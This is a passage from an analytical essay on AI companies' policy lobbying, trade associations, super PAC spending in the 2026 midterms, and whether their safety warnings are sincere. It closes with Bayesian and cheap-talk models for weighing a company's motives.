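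Anthropic differs from the other companies on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a tax and spending bill. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* that June, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When Anthropic (2026) set out its priorities in February, it still opposed overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

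Sacks would reply that this position is also profitable, because Anthropic already does what SB 53 requires and its competitors may not. This argument is stronger for SB 53 than for preemption in general. A ten-year ban would also have spared Anthropic any state laws on liability, chatbots or hiring software, where it has no obvious advantage. Opposing the ban damaged its relations with an administration that could restrict its products. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks accusing the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California, and portrays the statement Amodei issued afterwards as an attempt to calm investors.

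### Opposing a bill through a trade association

Several entries in the table give only the position of a company's trade groups. A trade group collects dues from its members and lobbies in its own name, so a company can help pay for a campaign against a bill without signing a letter, and can still say publicly that it has taken no position.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act, as did Tech:NYC, which represents those three companies and Microsoft. In November 2026 CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, was leading the industry's campaign for a single set of national AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By then the industry had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal floor, a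 minimum standard that states could exceed.

Microsoft was the clearest example of a company appearing on both sides. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That same month Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, publicly warned that such a ban would hold the field back. Horvitz may have disagreed with his employer's lobbyists, but people who heard only him would have had the wrong idea of what Microsoft was asking senators to do.

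An association's letter is weaker evidence of a member's position than the member's own letter. The few members who feel strongly about a bill tend to decide what the association says, because the others have little reason to object. A company that does object can say so or leave, as Apple did in 2009 when it resigned from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to climate rules. An AI company that publicly praises safety laws but keeps paying dues to groups that fight them has at least decided that the disagreement isn't worth resigning over.

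Anthropic also lobbies through associations. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centres in 2025.

### How much the industry lobbies

Tanglis and O'Grady searched the lobbying reports filed with the US House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. About 90% of the 2025 group mentioned AI specifically.

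Many lobbyists have several clients, so the study also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. A lobbyist with five clients counts once in the 3,570 but as five pairings. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres grew fastest, from 68 to 406, according to Tanglis and O'Grady.

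The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Google 45. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients the study lists, all of which had at least 28. Intuit, best known for its tax software, had 51, but a lobbyist who raised AI once in a year of tax work counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Most of the lobbying came from companies outside the technology industry, such as hospitals, banks and arms makers.

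The count also misses lobbyists who may have worked on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" in their reports, because the search would not have found that term. The filings rarely show which side a lobbyist took. Public Citizen, which wants stricter rules, blames the lobbyists for the lack of federal regulation. The growth in their number fits that explanation, but lobbyists also take up issues on which Congress seems likely to act.

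Companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying. For 2024, Meta reported about $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million (up from $260,000 a year earlier) and Anthropic $720,000 (up from $280,000). These totals cover every subject, and much of Meta's spending went to issues such as children's safety and competition law. They exclude lobbying in the states, where most AI laws have passed, and campaign money, which has become far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

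### What companies asked the White House for in 2025

Lobbying reports rarely show what a company asked for, but in early 2025 many companies put their requests in writing when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The administration had received 10,068 comments by the March deadline. For the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to classify all of them.

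The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sorted each comment by type of sender and by up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In an initial test, it agreed with an OpenAI model on about 99% of senders and about 85% of outlooks. Both models could still be wrong, and the outlooks overlap a good deal. After the researchers discarded 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association as well as private citizens. The close reading of the company submissions is more useful than this sorting.

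Most of these companies wanted light regulation, and many wanted the federal government to override the states. They also often asked for policies that suited their own business. Meta, which published its models' weights, opposed export controls on open weights, while Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing for classified government work, urged the government to use more AI in defence and intelligence. Investors in start-ups attacked rules that would make developers liable for what users do with a model.

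Anthropic was the main exception on safety, writing that if AI systems turned out to pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". The administration had asked for ways to remove barriers to American leadership, so a company hoping to please it had no reason to propose a new requirement. This may partly explain why the other companies said nothing about danger.

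Written requests are only one way to influence policy, and perhaps not the most effective. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by persuading officials that one risk deserves attention before another. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, often through funding, and nine control of information that regulators need. These are the impressions of a small group, and they don't show how often any of this changed a law. Agenda-setting, which lobbying reports don't record, is how a company would act on the selection claim, by pressing the sincere concerns whose remedies suit it.

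### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them.

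Public First wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its central non-profit, Public First Action, which is tied to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the policies it supported were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer" because they would bring it more scrutiny. In July it gave another $20 million and stated that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

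That restriction may have a limited effect. If Public First Action already planned to spend $20 million on public education, Anthropic's money would free the same amount of other donors' money for elections. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, mostly from other donors, since Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

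Anthropic's $40 million in gifts was more than fifty times its 2024 federal lobbying spending, but only about 0.25% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company could afford the gifts whether it made them out of concern or to gain favourable rules. Some of the policies the gifts support, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Meta set up its own committees in August and September 2025, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. By February 2026 the *New York Times* put Meta's planned spending at $65 million. Meta concentrated on state legislatures, which were writing the laws it wanted Congress to override. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that both sides of the argument over regulation were soon spending on state races.

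The largest fight was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending for and against him at $21.3 million, while Sataua's figures add up to about $23 million. Leading the Future made an example of Bores, who lost in June, but it did not get a friendlier nominee, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

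OpenAI had backed the signed version of Bores's law six months earlier. The money spent against Bores came from a committee that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, not from the company, so OpenAI can truthfully say it supported the act. An analyst should record Brockman's donation separately from OpenAI's position but not ignore it, since he helps run the company and owns part of it. OpenAI's staff also have a stake in its success, yet *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that their donations favoured the other side. Those workers either cared about more than the value of their shares or didn't think regulation would reduce it.

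Many of the advertisements were not about AI regulation. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration authorities, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed the network. Its advertisements for Republicans tended to praise their loyalty to Trump. Public First's early advertisements for Republicans were closer to technology policy, covering children's online safety and chip exports to China. The industry would presumably have advertised its support for light regulation if it had thought voters wanted it.

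**The results.** AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it went on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went on contested general elections, according to Sledge. Sataua gives these amounts for the closest races and for the New York primary:

| Race | Network and choice | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
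| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied committee, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
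| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

AI companies' support for Graham became a liability in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. But Democrats did very well everywhere that night, so most Republicans in close races would have lost even if AI companies had not helped them.

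A network's overall win rate is a poor guide to its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future is modelled, could advertise a success rate of about 92% because it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, along with 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the group finished with just over $20 million left, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

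### What came before each change of position

If a company changes its position soon after new evidence of danger, a funding round or a share sale, that event may explain the change. In 2026, new evidence and financial events kept occurring within weeks of each other, which made it difficult to tell which explained a change.

In its largest change, Anthropic went from mostly asking for transparency in 2025 to writing by July 2026 that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It cited the rapid progress of AI, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had discovered thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic made that discovery before the change, but it had also already submitted its draft prospectus, nine days before Amodei's June essay called for the power to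 block releases.

The content of the new position is weak evidence that concern about cyberattacks, rather than the share sale, prompted it. Mandatory tests for cyberattack skills are a natural response to a model that finds flaws in every browser. The share sale is a less likely reason to request them, because a government that can block a release can also block the revenue from it. However, the discovery of the flaws also mattered commercially, because it showed customers how capable Anthropic's models had become.

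OpenAI's changes in position followed political events more often than signs of danger or financial pressure. It asked for preemption two months after Trump returned to office. It backed the RAISE Act after the governor had weakened it and California had imposed similar duties, so the bill would have added almost nothing to what OpenAI already had to do. Altman's support for a slowdown in September 2026 is harder to attribute to one of these causes, because it followed both the July break-in at Hugging Face and the worries about OpenAI's valuation reported in June.

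Meta's position barely changed. It became more supportive of SB 53 only after the bill had passed, and Zuckerberg did not want to join the slowdown. Meta had seen the same public evidence of danger as the other companies, so that evidence alone can't explain why they changed their positions and Meta didn't. The economic explanation fits, since Meta has a profitable advertising business and no share sale to prepare for, but Zuckerberg may simply think the danger is smaller.

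The bills before Congress in 2026 made companies' positions harder to interpret because they combined what safety advocates wanted with what most of the industry wanted. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI's dangers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September paired preemption with stronger safety rules, including a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company might endorse the Senate draft because it wants the safety rules, or accept those rules to be free of state laws. Its lobbying would reveal more about its priorities if the two parts were separated and it had to choose which to keep.

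According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats then won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had influenced their vote. Companies that want national rules will probably have to accept stricter ones than they could have got in 2025. If Google or Meta endorses strong federal regulation in the next few months, the election will be enough to explain it, so the endorsement alone will not show that the company has become more worried about its models.

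## Evidence for and against sincere safety motives

An endorsement of strict federal rules after the November election would be weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Their statements from before they had anything to sell are better evidence, as are the sacrifices they have made since.

In October 2026, Alexander made the fullest case that the companies' warnings are sincere. He rejects three cynical explanations as "clearly false": that companies call AI dangerous to make it sound powerful, to distract from more immediate problems such as plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments to trust only a few large firms with it. He argues that experts without company ties are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

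### The survey of 1,580 researchers

Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is the 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. The finding on extinction comes from this survey, in which 72% of respondents also wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The survey's value depends on who answered it. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues, and its *FAQ* describes the other years' surveys as very similar. AI Impacts reports that 2,778 people responded out of 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. To avoid attracting mainly those who were already worried, the team paid participants and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation.

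One version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The wording also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

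In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Alexander's "over half" for 2024 is at or above the top of that range. Researchers may have become more worried after 2023, or the 2024 figure may come from a wording that produces higher estimates.

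Some researchers refused to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading them because he thought such questions promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents refused because of their opinions. If everyone in that tenth would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the highest 2023 figure falls only from 51% to about 47%.

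A stronger response bias would lower the estimate more. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, the safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. If p is the true share of worried researchers, their share among respondents is 3p / (3p + 1 − p). If that share is 40%, p is about 18%, less than half the reported figure.

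Bias that large seems unlikely. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, though this checks only the median, not the share above 10%. By contrast, when researchers put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%. Even if only a fifth of the field gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, that would be far too many people for a few companies to have recruited into a marketing campaign.

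### Whether outsiders are equally worried

The survey does not sufficiently support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned." AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median answers from academic and industry researchers were both at least 5%, but the two medians could still differ considerably.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The academics' doubts were strongest about runaway self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a main reason for the slowdown call.

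That gap may have narrowed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 safety event, describes university researchers as still a bit more cautious about predictions, but adds that AI can already do so much that "not much speculation is needed". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

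Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning about the risks the same year. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Still, financial interest explains LeCun's view more easily than Hinton's or Bengio's.

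The independence of AI safety research organisations is harder to establish. Olson notes that many of them employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and use the companies' models for free. Anthropic has suggested METR as an outside evaluator, but competitors object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The views of university researchers are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders agree with Anthropic than the views of these groups.

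### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Amodei joined a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford with no AI product to advertise, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

The record supports a narrower version of Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those days. MIRI (2014) published a list of disagreements from the discussion, and Amodei usually took the less worried side. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it aims for them instead of human happiness. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, thought this kind of failure was implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only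 answers questions. Early in Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei doubted that an AI built with opaque statistical methods "would necessarily be dangerous".

A list of disagreements omits what the participants agreed on. When Yudkowsky said in 2013 that an error in the part of a system that controls how it modifies itself could twist its future purpose, Amodei answered, "Right, clearly." Amodei described a similar danger in September 2026. He seems to have taken the problem seriously in 2013 but thought it more manageable than he does now. If his concern was sincere, one would expect it to grow as AI became more capable, and it did, but his financial stake grew over the same years.

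Amodei's preferred remedy also predates Anthropic. Alexander quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander cites, Hedley suggested to executives that a coalition of AI developers might eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

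Amodei wanted developers to coordinate nine years before the slowdown call, when OpenAI was a non-profit and Anthropic did not exist. This is the best evidence against the claim that he chose his remedy to suit Anthropic. But export controls on chips and the exact form of the speed limit came later, and Anthropic's interests could have influenced those details.

Sam Altman's record shows that an early belief can be a poor predictor of what a company later asks for. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that governments should regulate it. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", though he still supported light rules. He may have believed in the danger the whole time,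 but a forecast based on his 2015 posts would have had him asking for much stricter regulation in 2025.

Investor pressure might explain such a change, though investors have less power over Anthropic because of its founders' special shares. Even so, in the month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. If Amodei's early beliefs still guide the company, so does a later belief that staying at the frontier is its safest course.

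### People who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then founded a non-profit that warns about AI. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing employees' shares after its exit terms became public, so he may have lost little. This hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

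Alexander writes that Jacob Coxon "likely" gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the shares began trading. Coxon also described what he had heard at work in the thread announcing his resignation, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private.

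Coxon was attacking both of his former employers, so he had no obvious reason to vouch for their sincerity. If he is right, the companies understate their leaders' fears in public, whereas a company using danger as advertising would exaggerate them. But he is only one witness, and a researcher who trains models may not know why the policy team chose a particular bill.

The resignations are much better evidence about the people who left than about those who stayed. Kokotajlo and Coxon both concluded that their employers were behaving recklessly. An executive can share their fear and still disagree about what to do, but the executive's sincerity then needs separate evidence. Some people who stayed state their fears openly. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's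 *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Would the alleged plots make business sense?

Alexander's point about "dumb" plots works best against the claim that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from AI's immediate harms. If the companies hoped this would make people forget about data centres, it didn't work. A Gallup survey in 2026 found that 71% of Americans opposed new AI data centres in their own communities, according to *Why the AI industry wants to be saved from itself* (2026), an opinion article in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea directly in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain, published in 2025, and found that reading about existential danger did not make participants less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

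The explanation that the warnings are advertising is harder to dismiss, because a warning can impress one audience while alarming another. The *Express Tribune* article quotes the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who thinks the "tech lords" are confessing to a sin to claim the glory. But a company that wanted only to sound powerful could boast about its products' skills in mathematics or programming without suggesting that they might kill people. The warnings also give legislators a reason to restrict the product, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that they could help plaintiffs in court.

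Regulatory capture can be a sensible strategy if it protects a company from competitors. Limits on open-weight models would benefit Anthropic even if a testing law with a generous exemption would not. Evidence that a plan would lose money is enough to show that a well-informed, selfish executive would avoid it, but not that nobody tried it, because companies also pursue bad plans.

### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

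When a policy position harms a company, the harm is evidence of conviction only if the company expected it when it took the position. It is evidence of conviction about safety only if the position also concerned safety. Some of Anthropic's troubles with the US government meet these conditions much better than others.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the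 designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic foresaw much of this cost. Officials had threatened the designation before the company gave its final answer, so it knew it was risking more than a defence contract worth up to $200 million. It warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decided, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, but the company could not have counted on that in February.

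The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but less direct evidence that the call for a slowdown is sincere. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly for safety reasons, because he thought current models were too unreliable to operate them without a person. His objection to mass surveillance was about civil liberties. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to refuse, since it competes for researchers, many of whom would dislike working on either. The recruiting benefit was probably much smaller than the risk of losing every customer who does business with the Pentagon.

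On 10 June 2026 Amodei published his essay asking for a government power to block dangerous models. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. Amodei can hardly have expected officials to use an existing power against his own company that week.

His position probably did not cause the order either. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which suggests that officials were reacting to what the newest models could do. Anthropic's public warnings may have added to their concern, and the Pentagon dispute may have made them less friendly. But an analyst can infer very little about Anthropic's motives from the fact that it lost access to customers for 19 days under an order it did not expect.

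CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation is hard to describe as a consequence of Anthropic's positions, because it covers companies with such different lobbying records. It seems to have more to do with incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and a company that had never mentioned catastrophic risk could have faced the same questions.

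### Would believers stop?

David Sacks and the economist Dean Baker have raised the simpler objection that if the heads of AI companies believe their products could kill everyone, they could stop making them, or agree among themselves to stop. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and few people would keep running a chemical plant with those odds. The *Express Tribune* article similarly argues that a real fear of extinction would not have produced the September plan, which is phased, mostly voluntary and exempts military uses.

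The companies' behaviour that autumn gives the objection some support. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth new model in seven weeks. These releases do not contradict Amodei's plan, which would slow development, not sales. But anyone who read the September posts as a promise of restraint would have had trouble seeing any change from outside the companies.

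The usual reply is that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to others. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in July that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is a reasonable explanation of why someone could sincerely fear AI and still build it.

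This argument is less convincing against the suggestion that the companies could agree to stop. Antitrust law is a real obstacle, and an agreement without Chinese developers might achieve little. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. But companies can design the inspections and triggers for a pause before anyone has agreed to one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement with a comment that he would like developers to start on this voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

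Sacks also makes it hard for the companies to prove him wrong. He dared them to slow down by themselves, but Olson reports that he and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. If racing is taken as evidence that the companies don't believe their warnings, and slowing together as evidence that they want protection, only a developer willing to fall behind could prove its sincerity. A sincere developer that kept racing because it thought it was more careful than its competitors would be judged insincere.

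The companies' belief that they are more careful than their competitors is the weakest part of their reply. Every leading developer can say that the world is safer if it leads, but at most one of them can be right. Executives also formed this belief when they already held shares that could bias them. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and now leads one of the strongest companies in it. He may have made the race safer by joining, but his competitors have also had to move faster to keep up with Claude.

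The reply also does not explain why a leading developer should give up so little of its lead. A company four months ahead can pause for three and still be ahead when it resumes, though it would lose some sales. Anthropic took a step of this kind when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Whether it could safely have waited longer depends on how far ahead it was. If a company published its estimate of its lead and how much of that lead it was willing to give up for safety, its argument about competitors would be much easier to check.

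## How to weigh a company's safety argument against its interests

David Sacks has treated both racing and coordinating a slowdown as signs that AI companies don't believe their own warnings. Scott Alexander concluded from much the same record that the warnings are sincere. For each fact, an analyst can compare how likely it would be if the company cared about safety with how likely it would be if the company cared only about money.

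### Updating a belief about motive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, combines the two answers:

odds after = odds before × (probability under a safety motive ÷ probability under an economic motive)

Suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to have a safety motive or an economic one, and then hears it call for a testing law. She thinks a company with a safety motive would make this statement with probability 0.6 and a company with an economic motive with probability 0.4. The ratio is 1.5, so her belief in the safety motive rises from 50% to 60%. If an economic motive would produce the statement with probability only 0.1, the ratio is 6 and her belief rises to about 86%. The same statement is stronger evidence of a safety motive in the second case because a company with an economic motive is much less likely to make it.

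People's starting estimates also matter. After the stronger statement, someone who began at 20% would reach 60%, and someone who began at 80% would reach 96%. Sacks and Alexander could therefore agree on how strongly each fact counts as evidence and still disagree about Amodei.

The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent. Three independent statements with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 50% to about 77%. If one communications team wrote all three, the second and third add almost no evidence.

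Bayes' rule also limits what Sacks can count against the companies. The probabilities of everything a developer might do have to add up to 100% under each motive, so if some conduct is less likely from a sincere developer, other conduct must be more likely. Here is one set of numbers that would make both racing and joint slowing count against sincerity, starting from even odds:

| What the developer does | Probability if sincere | Probability if it wants only profit | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
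|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Slows down with competitors | 30% | 38% | 44% |
| Slows down alone | 20% | 2% | 91% |

Sacks's position is consistent on these numbers, but neither racing nor joint slowing gives him much evidence of greed. Either would be strong evidence only if he thought a sincere developer would very probably slow down alone. A sincere developer might not, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to competitors.

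### Why mixed motives need a scale

Most companies care about both safety and money, so it is more useful to estimate w, the weight a company gives to other people's losses relative to its own profit, than to ask which of the two motivates it.

Suppose a company will pay up to w dollars to prevent each dollar of harm to others, and an analyst thinks w is equally likely to be 0, 0.2 or 1. The company then supports a law that would cost it $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm. It would have opposed the law if w were 0, so 0.2 and 1 remain, at 50% each. Later it opposes a law that would cost it $5 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm. It would have supported that law if w were 1, so w must be 0.2, which means the company cares about harm to others but will pay at most 20 cents to prevent a dollar of it.

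On a scale between safety and money, both decisions fit the same motive. An analyst who labeled each decision as one or the other would have attributed the first to safety and the second to money, and might have called the company hypocritical.

In practice, a company may oppose the second law because it thinks the law would prevent far less than $10 billion of harm. Its founders, lobbyists and investors may also have different values of w, and their influence over its decisions can change, so an estimate of w from 2023 may no longer be accurate after a share sale.

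### What an interested expert can convey

Officials also want to know how dangerous AI is, and a company often knows more about that than they do. Economists call statements cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making them and listeners can't check them at once. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from cheap talk by an expert whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

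In a simple version of their model, the danger from a new AI system, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The company knows θ and the government doesn't. After hearing from the company, the government chooses how strict a rule to impose, a. It wants a to equal θ. The company wants a rule that is stricter by an amount b, its bias, perhaps because the rule would hurt its competitors. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the one it wants:

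government's loss = (a − θ)²

company's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Suppose b is 0.1. If the government believed the company's exact figures, the company would report a danger of 0.6 whenever the real danger was 0.5. Officials who understood this would subtract 0.1, so the company would exaggerate more, and officials would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the government sets its rule at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which one the government chooses. At any lower level of danger it prefers 0.15, because 0.65 would be too strict even for a company that likes strict rules, so it has no reason to lie.

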